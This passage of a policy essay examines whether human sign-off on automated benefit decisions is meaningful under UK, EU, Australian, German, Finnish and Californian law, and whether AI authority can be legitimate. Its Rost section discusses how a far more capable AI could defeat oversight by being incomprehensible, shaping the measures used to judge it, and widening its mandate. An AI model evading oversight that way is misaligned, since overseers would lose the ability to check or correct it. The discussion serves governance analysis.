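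McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how companies should supply a competent, trained and authorised overseer, or how anyone would enforce that requirement. Article 26 does give a regulator grounds to object if managers discourage overrides, as some did in Poland's employment service, but the regulator would first have to find out that this was happening.

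### How the UK changed its rule

The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Parliament rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

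The new articles in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject* define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. If a solely automated decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

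The relaxation helps Pritchard's agency less than it helps most organisations, because Article 22B still restricts automated decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. The agency could fully automate a disability decision only with her explicit consent, or if a contract or law provided a basis for the decision and the processing served a substantial public interest. The restriction would not apply to a student grant decision that used no such data.

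The articles don't define "meaningful". Article 22D lets a minister define it by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. A future government with a large backlog could therefore decide whether a particular kind of sign-off counts as meaningful involvement without passing another act.

Until then, organisations look to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO has long held that human involvement must be active and more than token, and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the draft reinforces this position. The draft also leaves out systems that only apply a rule people have already set, such as a till that declines one type of payment card. Comparing a score with an eight-point threshold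 looks like applying such a rule, but working out the score from medical letters does not.

Under older ICO guidance, an organisation should look for human involvement at the step that "overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. Someone who only supplies data to the system does not count. The clerk who scanned Pritchard's letter influenced the result more than anyone else in the building, but by this test his part was not meaningful involvement.

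Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. A review before the decision helps determine whether the decision counts as automated. A review can also be one of the duties an organisation owes under data protection law, as when someone subject to an automated decision asks for a human. This creates an awkward incentive, because the agency owes Pritchard none of the four safeguards in Article 22C if the officer's click counts as meaningful, but would owe her all four if there were no officer. A weak reviewer whom the law accepts can therefore leave her worse off than having no reviewer, apart from any right of appeal she has under benefits law.

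Chambers, a legal publisher, sets out the same choice for employers. They can either admit to automating decisions and provide the safeguards, or redesign the process so that humans are meaningfully involved. Many may be doing neither. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations apply the requirement of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### Parliament's call for an independent reviewer

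On 14 September 2026 a committee of both Houses published a report on AI and human rights. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants a reviewer informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government department's chief scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view and the power to do so in the time available.

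Independence is a hard standard to meet. The experiments on confirmation bias suggest that seeing an answer first affects how people read the evidence, so an officer who starts from a score of four has probably lost some independence before she opens the file. To follow the committee's standard, an agency would have to hide the score until she had recorded her own view.

The committee's view is a non-binding recommendation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

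### Rubber stamps and the duty to inquire

English law had rules about who must decide long before it had data protection law. They come from judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, usually without asking whether its decision was the best one. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, says that a public body considering automating its decisions must first ask whether it has the legal power to do so.

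When a statute gives a decision to a minister, courts accept that officials may make it in the minister's name, a principle named after the *Carltona* case of 1943. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns that nobody can assume the principle also covers delegation to software, since legislators often never considered it. An AI council that refused claims without clear authority in benefits law might be acting unlawfully even if its decisions were always right.

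A human sign-off does not necessarily solve this. Sales cites a case in which a home secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice and so abdicated his power. Officials may take advice, as long as the adviser does not in effect dictate the decision. Sales suggests that using an automated system could be lawful if the official can show that she exercised meaningful, not token, oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. These conditions closely follow the European regulators' 2018 guidance. Pritchard's officer might meet the second, but she would fail the third because she never saw the hospital letter.

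An official to whom the law gives discretion may follow a policy, but she must stay willing to depart from it in an unusual case. Sales thinks this may confine AI to assisting with discretionary decisions, for instance by flagging claims that need a closer look, and he wants humans to act as "safety valves" in areas such as welfare. But he acknowledges that courts increasingly see consistent policies as good for the public, and that software can apply them consistently.

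The leading case on how much an official must find out before signing a decision is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*. In 1976 the education secretary ordered a council near Manchester to go ahead with a school reorganisation that its newly elected councillors had dropped, and the House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said a court should consider whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

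This *Tameside* duty gives officials wide discretion. They may rely on summaries, as ministers do every day, and nothing suggests that a summary is worthless merely because software wrote it. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court confirmed that the public body chooses how thoroughly to inquire, and that judges step in only if no reasonable body could have thought the inquiry sufficient.

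For Pritchard, much depends on what the agency knew. If it had tested the summaries on thousands of files and found them reliable, her officer could reasonably trust them. If engineers had reported that the system skipped rotated pages and nobody warned the officers, relying on the summary would be much harder to defend. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that writes for councils, points out that an authority also runs a risk when it cannot explain where an AI system's key inputs came from or how good they are. An agency that bought a scoring tool without asking the vendor how it handled unreadable pages would run that risk.

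Proving any of this could be difficult, because judicial review normally involves no witnesses and no automatic right to the other side's documents. Claimants rely instead on the public body's duty of candour, which requires it to explain all the relevant facts to the court. Sales expects that cases about automated systems will need more expert evidence, and sometimes cross-examination, which would make them slower and more expensive. Existing law already helps Pritchard in one way, because courts are reluctant to accept new reasons that an official produces after a challenge. The agency could not easily defend the refusal by having the officer read the file afterwards and write a better explanation.

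### Whether a decision needs a mind

An Australian taxpayer named Pintarich learned that an official letter does not always contain a decision. He owed tax and interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. Pintarich paid on time. The tax office then said it had never decided to cancel the remaining interest.

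In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that to make a decision, someone must reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The officer had produced the letter without considering whether to cancel the interest, so there was no decision that could bind the tax office. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that agencies increasingly make complex decisions without any human thought, and that the legal idea of a decision has to change with them.

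The majority's rule worked against a member of the public who had relied on an official letter, even though it might seem to protect people from machines. If an AI council awarded Pritchard her benefit and the agency later changed its mind, the agency could use the same reasoning to argue that no official had decided anything, so the award did not bind it. If the council refused her, she could argue that her claim was still undecided, but a tribunal that hears appeals against decisions might then be unable to hear her case.

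In SCHUFA, by contrast, the CJEU counted a number that nobody had thought about as a decision. It read the word "decision" broadly so that people would not lose their protection, while the Australian majority was deciding whether a letter bound the tax office. Legislators can remove the difficulty, as Australia's social security law does by treating a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision by the responsible official.

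The mental-process test also does little to prevent rubber-stamping. An officer who glances at a score of four and concludes that the claim should fail has gone through a mental process, however brief. The test requires her to reach a conclusion but sets no standard for how well she reaches it.

### Laws that permit or forbid full automation

Some legislatures have decided in advance which decisions software may make alone. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, VwVfG) has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment when a legal standard is vague and courts defer to the authority's judgement in applying it, as they do with exam marks. The German restriction is therefore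 wider than the UAE's ban on machine discretion, but weighing medical evidence would usually involve neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, because German courts can review it in full.

Germany has a separate rule for social benefits, which allows more automation. Under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, software may decide unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The agency must still consider relevant facts the claimant has supplied that the automatic process would miss. Under this rule, full automation might be lawful in Pritchard's case, but a refusal that ignored her hospital letter would not be. She would still have to notice the omission, and so would whoever programmed the system to send unusual cases to an official.

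Finland added general rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. Software may decide a case if no part of it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already handled the parts that do. People must write the processing rules in advance, based on the law. This requirement excludes models that learn their own rules from past cases. If the agency does not fully grant a person's request, that person must be able to ask for a free review by a human. The agency must also state in the decision that it was automated.

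A Finnish agency could therefore have a caseworker assess Pritchard's medical evidence and let software add up the points and issue the letter. It could not give the assessment to a council of language models, however accurate. This restriction keeps responsibility fairly easy to trace, but it also rules out systems that could assess a fluctuating illness better than a tired official. Huq would probably want to see the error rates before accepting that exclusion.

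California took a different approach in SB 1120, a health insurance law that came into force in January 2025. Software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that, and they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and their individual circumstances. Insurers may still let software approve care, so the law requires a human decision only where the outcome could harm the patient, much as the third position would for benefit refusals.

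The words "reviewing and considering" matter because doctors' signatures on denials were already common. Many states required a company doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were reportedly denying claims in 1.2 seconds each. A doctor who submits a batch of 50 denials without opening a file might satisfy a rule that a doctor must decide, but probably not one that requires him to consider each patient's history. California's regulators still have to find out what he did, and they can't learn that from a signed form.

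### How a rubber-stamping reviewer fares

These laws and proposals use five main tests for whether a decision counts as human, and several rules combine more than one. The table applies the tests to Pritchard's officer, who can return a draft but has two minutes per letter and seldom opens the file.

| Test | Where it appears | Result for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| A person is present | A literal reading of "solely" in GDPR Article 22 | Passes, since no letter goes out without her click |
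| The person is competent | AI Act Article 26, SB 1120 | Passes if the agency has trained her, though California would require a clinician |
| The person can override | AI Act Article 14, Sales | Passes on paper, but fails if her manager forbids it |
| The person is independent | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Fails, because the score and summary shape her view |
| The person actually reviewed the case | Amsterdam Court of Appeal, Sales, SB 1120 | Fails if she did not open the file |

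An agency can satisfy the first three tests with job descriptions, training records and a screen with the right buttons. These tests are convenient for regulators, who can apply them before the agency has refused anyone. But they cover only the officer's position, so the agency could pass them whatever she did with Pritchard's claim. Only the last two tests reliably catch rubber-stamping, and both need evidence from inside the decision process.

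That evidence is easy to misread because its meaning depends on how often the drafts are wrong. If 5% of the draft refusals are wrong, the officer receives about ten wrong letters a day. If she returned none in a month, the agency could hardly call her involvement meaningful. But if only one draft in 2,000 is wrong, she receives one every two weeks, and a month without returns shows very little. A log of which documents she opened is better evidence, though she could open each one briefly without reading it to satisfy the auditors. Testing whether she catches planted errors gives evidence that is harder to fake, as long as she can't recognise them.

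The tests of independence and actual review also apply case by case. Suppose the officer reads 20 of her 200 files properly each day and approves the rest unread. Under the UK's definition, 20 of those refusals might be human decisions and 180 solely automated ones. All 200 letters look the same, so Pritchard could not tell which kind she had received, and without a log the agency could not tell her either. The safest course for such an agency is to treat every refusal as automated and offer all 200 people the safeguards. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft recommends something similar where an organisation can't reliably tell which people a decision will affect significantly.

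## Whether citizens and democratic theory accept a machine's authority

Even if an agency met every legal test for human involvement, or a law removed the need for it, people might still deny that the agency's software had any right to refuse Joan Pritchard's claim. That complaint can refer to two kinds of legitimacy. *Normative* legitimacy is the right to rule, and philosophers argue over what confers it. *Perceived* legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has this right, which researchers can measure with surveys. People can be wrong about who has the right to decide, so evidence about one kind of legitimacy doesn't settle the other.

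### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts. *Input* legitimacy depends on who had a say, chiefly through elections and public debate. *Throughput* legitimacy depends on how the institution reached its decision, including whether it was open and accountable. *Output* legitimacy depends on how good the results are. Starke and Lünich (2020) describe all three in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* and then test them in an experiment.

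Pritchard had some input, though not much, when she voted for the legislators who set the eight-point threshold. Throughput covers whether anyone read her file and told her why the agency refused her. Output covers whether the benefit reaches the people who qualify. An AI council might improve output by making fewer errors than caseworkers, and it would not change input if the legislature still wrote the rules. Most of the dispute is therefore about throughput and how much of it people should give up for better results.

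People may value having a say mainly because of what it gets them. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money through a tedious task and paid 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for a system that gave them more influence over who received the money, and they would pay more for systems that offered more influence. Most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would pick organisations they approved of themselves. Engel concludes that they wanted input as a way of getting the output they preferred. On that reading, people might give up their say in return for reliably good results, although students choosing charities had much less to lose than a claimant who needs the money.

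### The threat of algocracy

Danaher objected to this trade in his 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. Modelling his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts, he argues that people can reasonably reject a procedure if they cannot understand it or take part in it, however good its results. That would hold even if some outcomes are better than others regardless of who decides, and algorithms find the better ones more reliably than voters or officials do. Handing decisions over becomes more tempting as the algorithms improve, so a society could drift into a system that works well but that its citizens cannot understand or take part in.

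Danaher considers both resisting such systems and accommodating them, for instance by making them easier to understand. He doubts that either would succeed without the loss of other things people value. Resistance means accepting worse decisions, and a simplified explanation may leave out whatever made the algorithm better than a person.

In Pritchard's case, anyone can follow the points table, but not how a language model weighs a clinic note against a hospital letter. She couldn't see a caseworker's reasoning either, but she could phone him and he could change his mind, which gives her a small part in the procedure. Danaher's argument is stronger against designs that remove the chance to persuade someone than against automation in general.

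### The central-bank reply

Citizens already live under procedures that they can't understand or take part in. Few people understand the models that a central bank uses to set interest rates, and the public doesn't vote on the rates. Legislatures gave central banks this power because elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term, even if it causes inflation later. Voters did not directly give constitutional courts and regulators their power either. If a legislature can authorise these bodies, it could presumably authorise an AI body to decide disability claims. If Danaher's argument rules out the AI body, it would seem to rule out central banks as well.

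This reply also avoids what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistaken belief that whoever knows best has a right to command. On the central-bank model, a statute gives the AI body its right to decide, and the body's accuracy is only the legislature's reason for passing that statute. Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority also supports the reply. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better at what they already had reason to do. They must be able to judge its record, but they don't have to understand its reasoning.

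Whether the analogy holds depends on what keeps central banks in check. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) lists published minutes, testimony to legislators and the power to replace the bank's leaders. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes three principles for AI: recognised public institutions should make its rules, ordinary people should be able to learn them, and anyone affected by a decision should get a genuine review of it. Abiri argues that good performance alone cannot produce perceived legitimacy, the paper's main concern, but a legislature could also write the principles into law as conditions.

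*Mandate.* A central bank often has a numerical target, such as 2% inflation, so anyone can check whether it succeeded. The legislature could give a disability body a similar target, such as a maximum share of wrongful refusals in files that a human panel decides again. It would also have to specify how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful award, since otherwise the vendor's training might determine that. Engel and colleagues gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people requires sacrificing one. In two versions, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three models were quite willing. A legislature that approved a model without examining its values would not know which values it was choosing.

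Abiri proposes a "public constitution" for the model, which a public institution would adopt, publish with reasons and revise through public procedures. This would partly provide the public approval that Green wants for every algorithm. A company's own rules cannot replace such a constitution. Abiri points to Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about online posts. Its procedures may make those decisions fairer, but they cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

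In some countries, a statute may not be enough to give a machine authority. Engel explains that German constitutional law requires both the decision and the decision-maker to trace back to the people. A statute must authorise any interference with freedom or property, and the official must owe the post to a government that parliament put in place. The law can accept exceptions for private bodies if they are explicitly justified, for example by superior expertise. An AI council could easily meet the first requirement. For the second, the legislature would have to justify an exception, or a responsible official would have to adopt the council's decisions.

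A central bank's minutes record the reasons for its decisions, which other economists can challenge. An AI council can also produce minutes, but they may not describe what caused its vote. Abiri accepts that nobody can fully explain every output and suggests substitutes, including a stable rulebook in plain language, a public log of changes and a short letter of reasons for each serious decision. In Pritchard's case, the rulebook might state how the system treats an illness that fluctuates. If the agency broke that rule, she could object without knowing anything about language models.

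A model is easier to dismiss than a central banker in that it has no fixed term and cannot sue. But a banker's replacement brings different views and is warned by the dismissal, whereas a new model may share the old one's errors and has no career to protect. The agency also needs people who can do the work while the model is being replaced. Rost's historical example of removable authority is the Roman dictator, who held emergency powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. An AI body has no neighbours or reputation to return to, as he did, so its removal would depend more on an expiry date in the statute.

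The analogy with central banks is weakest on review. An interest rate applies to everyone and no borrower can appeal against it, whereas a refusal singles out one person. Pritchard needs a tribunal that can reverse her decision, and central banks offer no model for one. Abiri wants the reviewer to be impartial, to have guaranteed access to the records, and to work to published deadlines. When an appeal succeeds, the agency should also amend the rule that caused the error.

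The analogy therefore supports an AI body well if it has a narrow mandate, an expiry date and appeals heard by humans. It supports a body that sets its own aims or hears its own appeals much less. Engin and colleagues would reject even the more limited body for decisions in their non-delegable core.

### An authority far more able than the people it governs

All of these safeguards require an outsider who can tell whether the body is doing its job. A legislator can question a central banker without being an economist because staff economists can brief her. Rost calls the underlying condition *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity in mental capacity between those who govern and those they govern. Rost argues that theories of government have always relied on it implicitly, because until now it has always held.

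Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution. It has a limited mandate that legislators must renew regularly, people have the legal power to override it, and it at least tries to do what they asked. Even under these generous assumptions, Rost finds several structural problems.

A system is *opaque* if people lack the tools to see its reasoning. Better research might provide those tools. A system is *incomprehensible* if people could see all of its reasoning and still not follow it. A 200-page court judgment may be hard to read, but it is comprehensible because a patient reader can follow it and disagree. If a system's advantage comes from thinking in ways people cannot, forcing it to reason in human terms would remove that advantage.

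Checks that used to be independent may also fail together. Suppose publication, questioning by legislators and the threat of replacement would each expose 70% of a body's serious failures. If the checks work independently, only 2.7% of those failures escape all three (0.3³). But if each check depends on whether the overseers can understand the body's work, all three may miss the same 30%. A committee can still ask a secretive central bank tough questions. But if the committee cannot judge the answers, it learns little from asking and doesn't know when to replace anyone.

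Raz's test is also hard to apply, because people need an independent way to judge the authority's record. A very capable system could influence the measures they use, and might be the only one able to check whether those measures still captured what people cared about. Its mandate could also grow without any abuse of power. Legislators who saw it do well at one task might sensibly give it another, and each vote would be democratic even if the legislature ended up with little left to decide.

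A further objection follows from Philip Pettit's theory that people are unfree whenever someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. On this view, even a benevolent system would dominate the people it served if nobody could effectively contest it. Someone who cares mainly about results could reply that a power nobody ever abuses does no harm, but people would still need some way to check that nobody was abusing it.

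Rost's conclusion may follow from the definitions. If legitimacy requires reasons that citizens can follow, a system whose reasons they can't follow will fail. Rost replies that the same criteria give varied results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and algorithmic sentencing doing poorly on legitimacy. That shows the criteria are useful for human institutions, but not that a far more capable system could ever meet them. Rost also replies, more convincingly, that the failure exposes an assumption about legitimacy, and people can then decide whether to keep it or look for a different basis.

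How much this matters depends on whether a decision is easier to check than to make. A tribunal can check whether a hospital letter describes monthly relapses, and whether the council took the letter into account, however clever the council is. A mistake in economic policy might show up only in a forecast that no person could produce. Rost suggests limiting very capable systems to areas where people can judge the outcomes, and having several systems check one another. Today's language models share errors, which suggests that the second safeguard would be weaker than it sounds.

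### Who people want to decide

Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy by describing the same decision to different people and varying who makes it. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich gave 572 members of a German-language online panel a short text on the EU's annual budget, with the same pie chart of the spending for everyone. One group read that politicians decide the budget, as they do in reality. A second group read about a possible system in which AI decides alone, and a third about one in which AI proposes the budget and politicians pass it. The table shows the differences in ratings, in points on five-point scales.

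| What people rated | AI alone, against politicians alone | AI proposes and politicians pass, against politicians alone | AI proposes and politicians pass, against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: people like me could influence it | −0.49 | −0.26 | +0.23 |
| Throughput: the process was fair | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.28 |
| Output: it will achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.14 (not significant) |
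| Output: I accept the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.37 |

AI alone did worst on every measure, but the effects were modest. The largest standardised effect was 0.25 and the other significant ones were between 0.11 and 0.19, where 0.1 is usually called small and 0.3 medium. On input, AI alone did worse than politicians alone, who themselves scored only 1.90 out of 5. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and 59% had been through higher education, so they may not represent the wider public.

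Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, used a larger sample of 1,205 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education. Either an AI system or a council of citizens proposed sites for wind turbines, and a regional authority gave final approval in both versions. People rated the citizens' council slightly higher for input, but their ratings of the fairness of the process and the quality of the result did not detectably differ. Describing energy as a matter of national security did not significantly change this. A real chance to take part made surprisingly little difference, though the AI version also used data on what residents would accept. The experiment cannot show how people would react to AI with the final say, because a human authority had it in both versions.

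*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that asked the Swiss public who should make seven decisions, including those on loans, hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. The first had 1,514 respondents in early 2022, and the second had 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT.

| Preferred arrangement, averaged over seven decisions | 2022 | 2023 |
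|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, a human always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with AI advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

In 2023 about two thirds of respondents wanted a human to decide, but nearly three quarters wanted AI to play some part. Support for humans deciding alone clearly rose between the two surveys, while the fall in support for AI deciding alone could be due to chance. Answers depended heavily on the stakes, and only about 3% would let AI decide without oversight whether to stop a patient's treatment. Two surveys cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, and public opinion may have shifted again since.

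Other research fits this preference for AI as a helper. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* found that people in the UK and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to letting it take democratic decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) found that more people chose AI than human assistance with community decisions, by 47.8% to 28.0% for spending local taxes and 45.4% to 27.2% for everyday administration. This need not contradict the Swiss results, because the CIP finding concerns assistance, and people may welcome a machine's help but still refuse to be governed by it.

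Trust can also rise while people's sense of control falls. In a British experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read that AI brought benefits in routine tasks trusted government more (an effect of 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.43) but felt they had less control. When the text stressed the risks, trust fell too. An agency that measured only trust could therefore miss the loss of control that worries Danaher.

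People also seem to care who writes the rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in seven countries, including Brazil, China, India and the United States. Participants tended to prefer public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies. Although they were judging how to regulate AI rather than who should decide a benefit claim, their preference fits Abiri's view that people look for a public author behind the rules.

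### A signature that changes nothing

In the budget experiment, acceptance was 0.37 points higher when politicians passed the AI's proposal than when the AI decided alone, although everyone saw the same pie chart. Human sign-off can therefore raise acceptance even when it doesn't change the result.

This does not quite prove that people will accept human approval that is only a formality. Participants who read that politicians passed the budget may have assumed that the politicians would have stopped a bad one. If so, they were valuing a safeguard, which is reasonable if the safeguard exists. But nobody outside Pritchard's agency can tell whether her officer provides one. If the officer catches almost no errors, her approval may make the public more willing to accept refusals that are no more accurate than before.

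Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations display rules and reviews that constrain very little. Research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which Abiri cites, suggests that form alone can persuade people. Chinese respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it had a legal form, without independent courts or guaranteed rights behind it. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than legal form.

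The effect may disappear if people learn how little the reviewer does. *Balancing automation and discretion* describes a study in which 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and to apply for social housing. Some dealt with AI alone, some with AI under human supervision, and some with a human advised by AI. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, which is unsurprising with about 14 people in each. In interviews, however, participants said they wanted human involvement to be meaningful and not just symbolic.

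A better test would be to tell one group that an officer approves each refusal, and another that the officer spends two minutes on each and sends back one in 200. About 150 people per group would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the budget experiment. If acceptance in the second group fell to the level for AI alone, it would mean that the first group's higher acceptance depended on assuming a real review that wasn't taking place.

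### What the surveys leave out

Most participants know little about the systems they are judging. Baumann and colleagues explained AI with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, and told people not to think of machines that surpass human intelligence. That was sensible for a survey about existing technology, but the answers therefore don't apply to Rost's case. The wind-turbine study appeared in 2026 but used answers from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. People also need to know how often each decision-maker is wrong. Someone who would reject an AI council in the abstract might accept it after learning that it made fewer errors than caseworkers. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev had 1,213 American adults each judge five proposals for using algorithms in government. Their design included accuracy, along with explanations, oversight and human involvement.

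Opinions about AI also depend on what people think of the officials it would replace. *Ad Machina* describes an experiment with about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024, based on the idea that people might prefer AI to the opposing party's politicians but not to their own. If that is right, support for machine authority could rise and fall with elections even if the machine did not change. A claimant whom caseworkers have treated badly may likewise choose the AI because it is the only alternative, and better caseworkers might satisfy her just as well.

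The largest gap in these studies is that almost nobody in them lost anything. Legitimacy is tested by whether people accept decisions that go against them, which political scientists call *losers' consent*. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) came closer to testing this. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues, and a visual display showed them alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions they disagreed with, and those who explored the display saw the process as more legitimate. AI with no authority over a decision may therefore help people accept it by showing them whom it affects.

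Losing an income is much more serious than disagreeing with a policy. An agency that already uses both caseworkers and an AI council could assign claims to them at random, tell each claimant who decided, and ask the people it refused whether the decision was fair. It should ask again after the appeals, because Pritchard's opinion of the council might change once she learned that it had misread her hospital letter.
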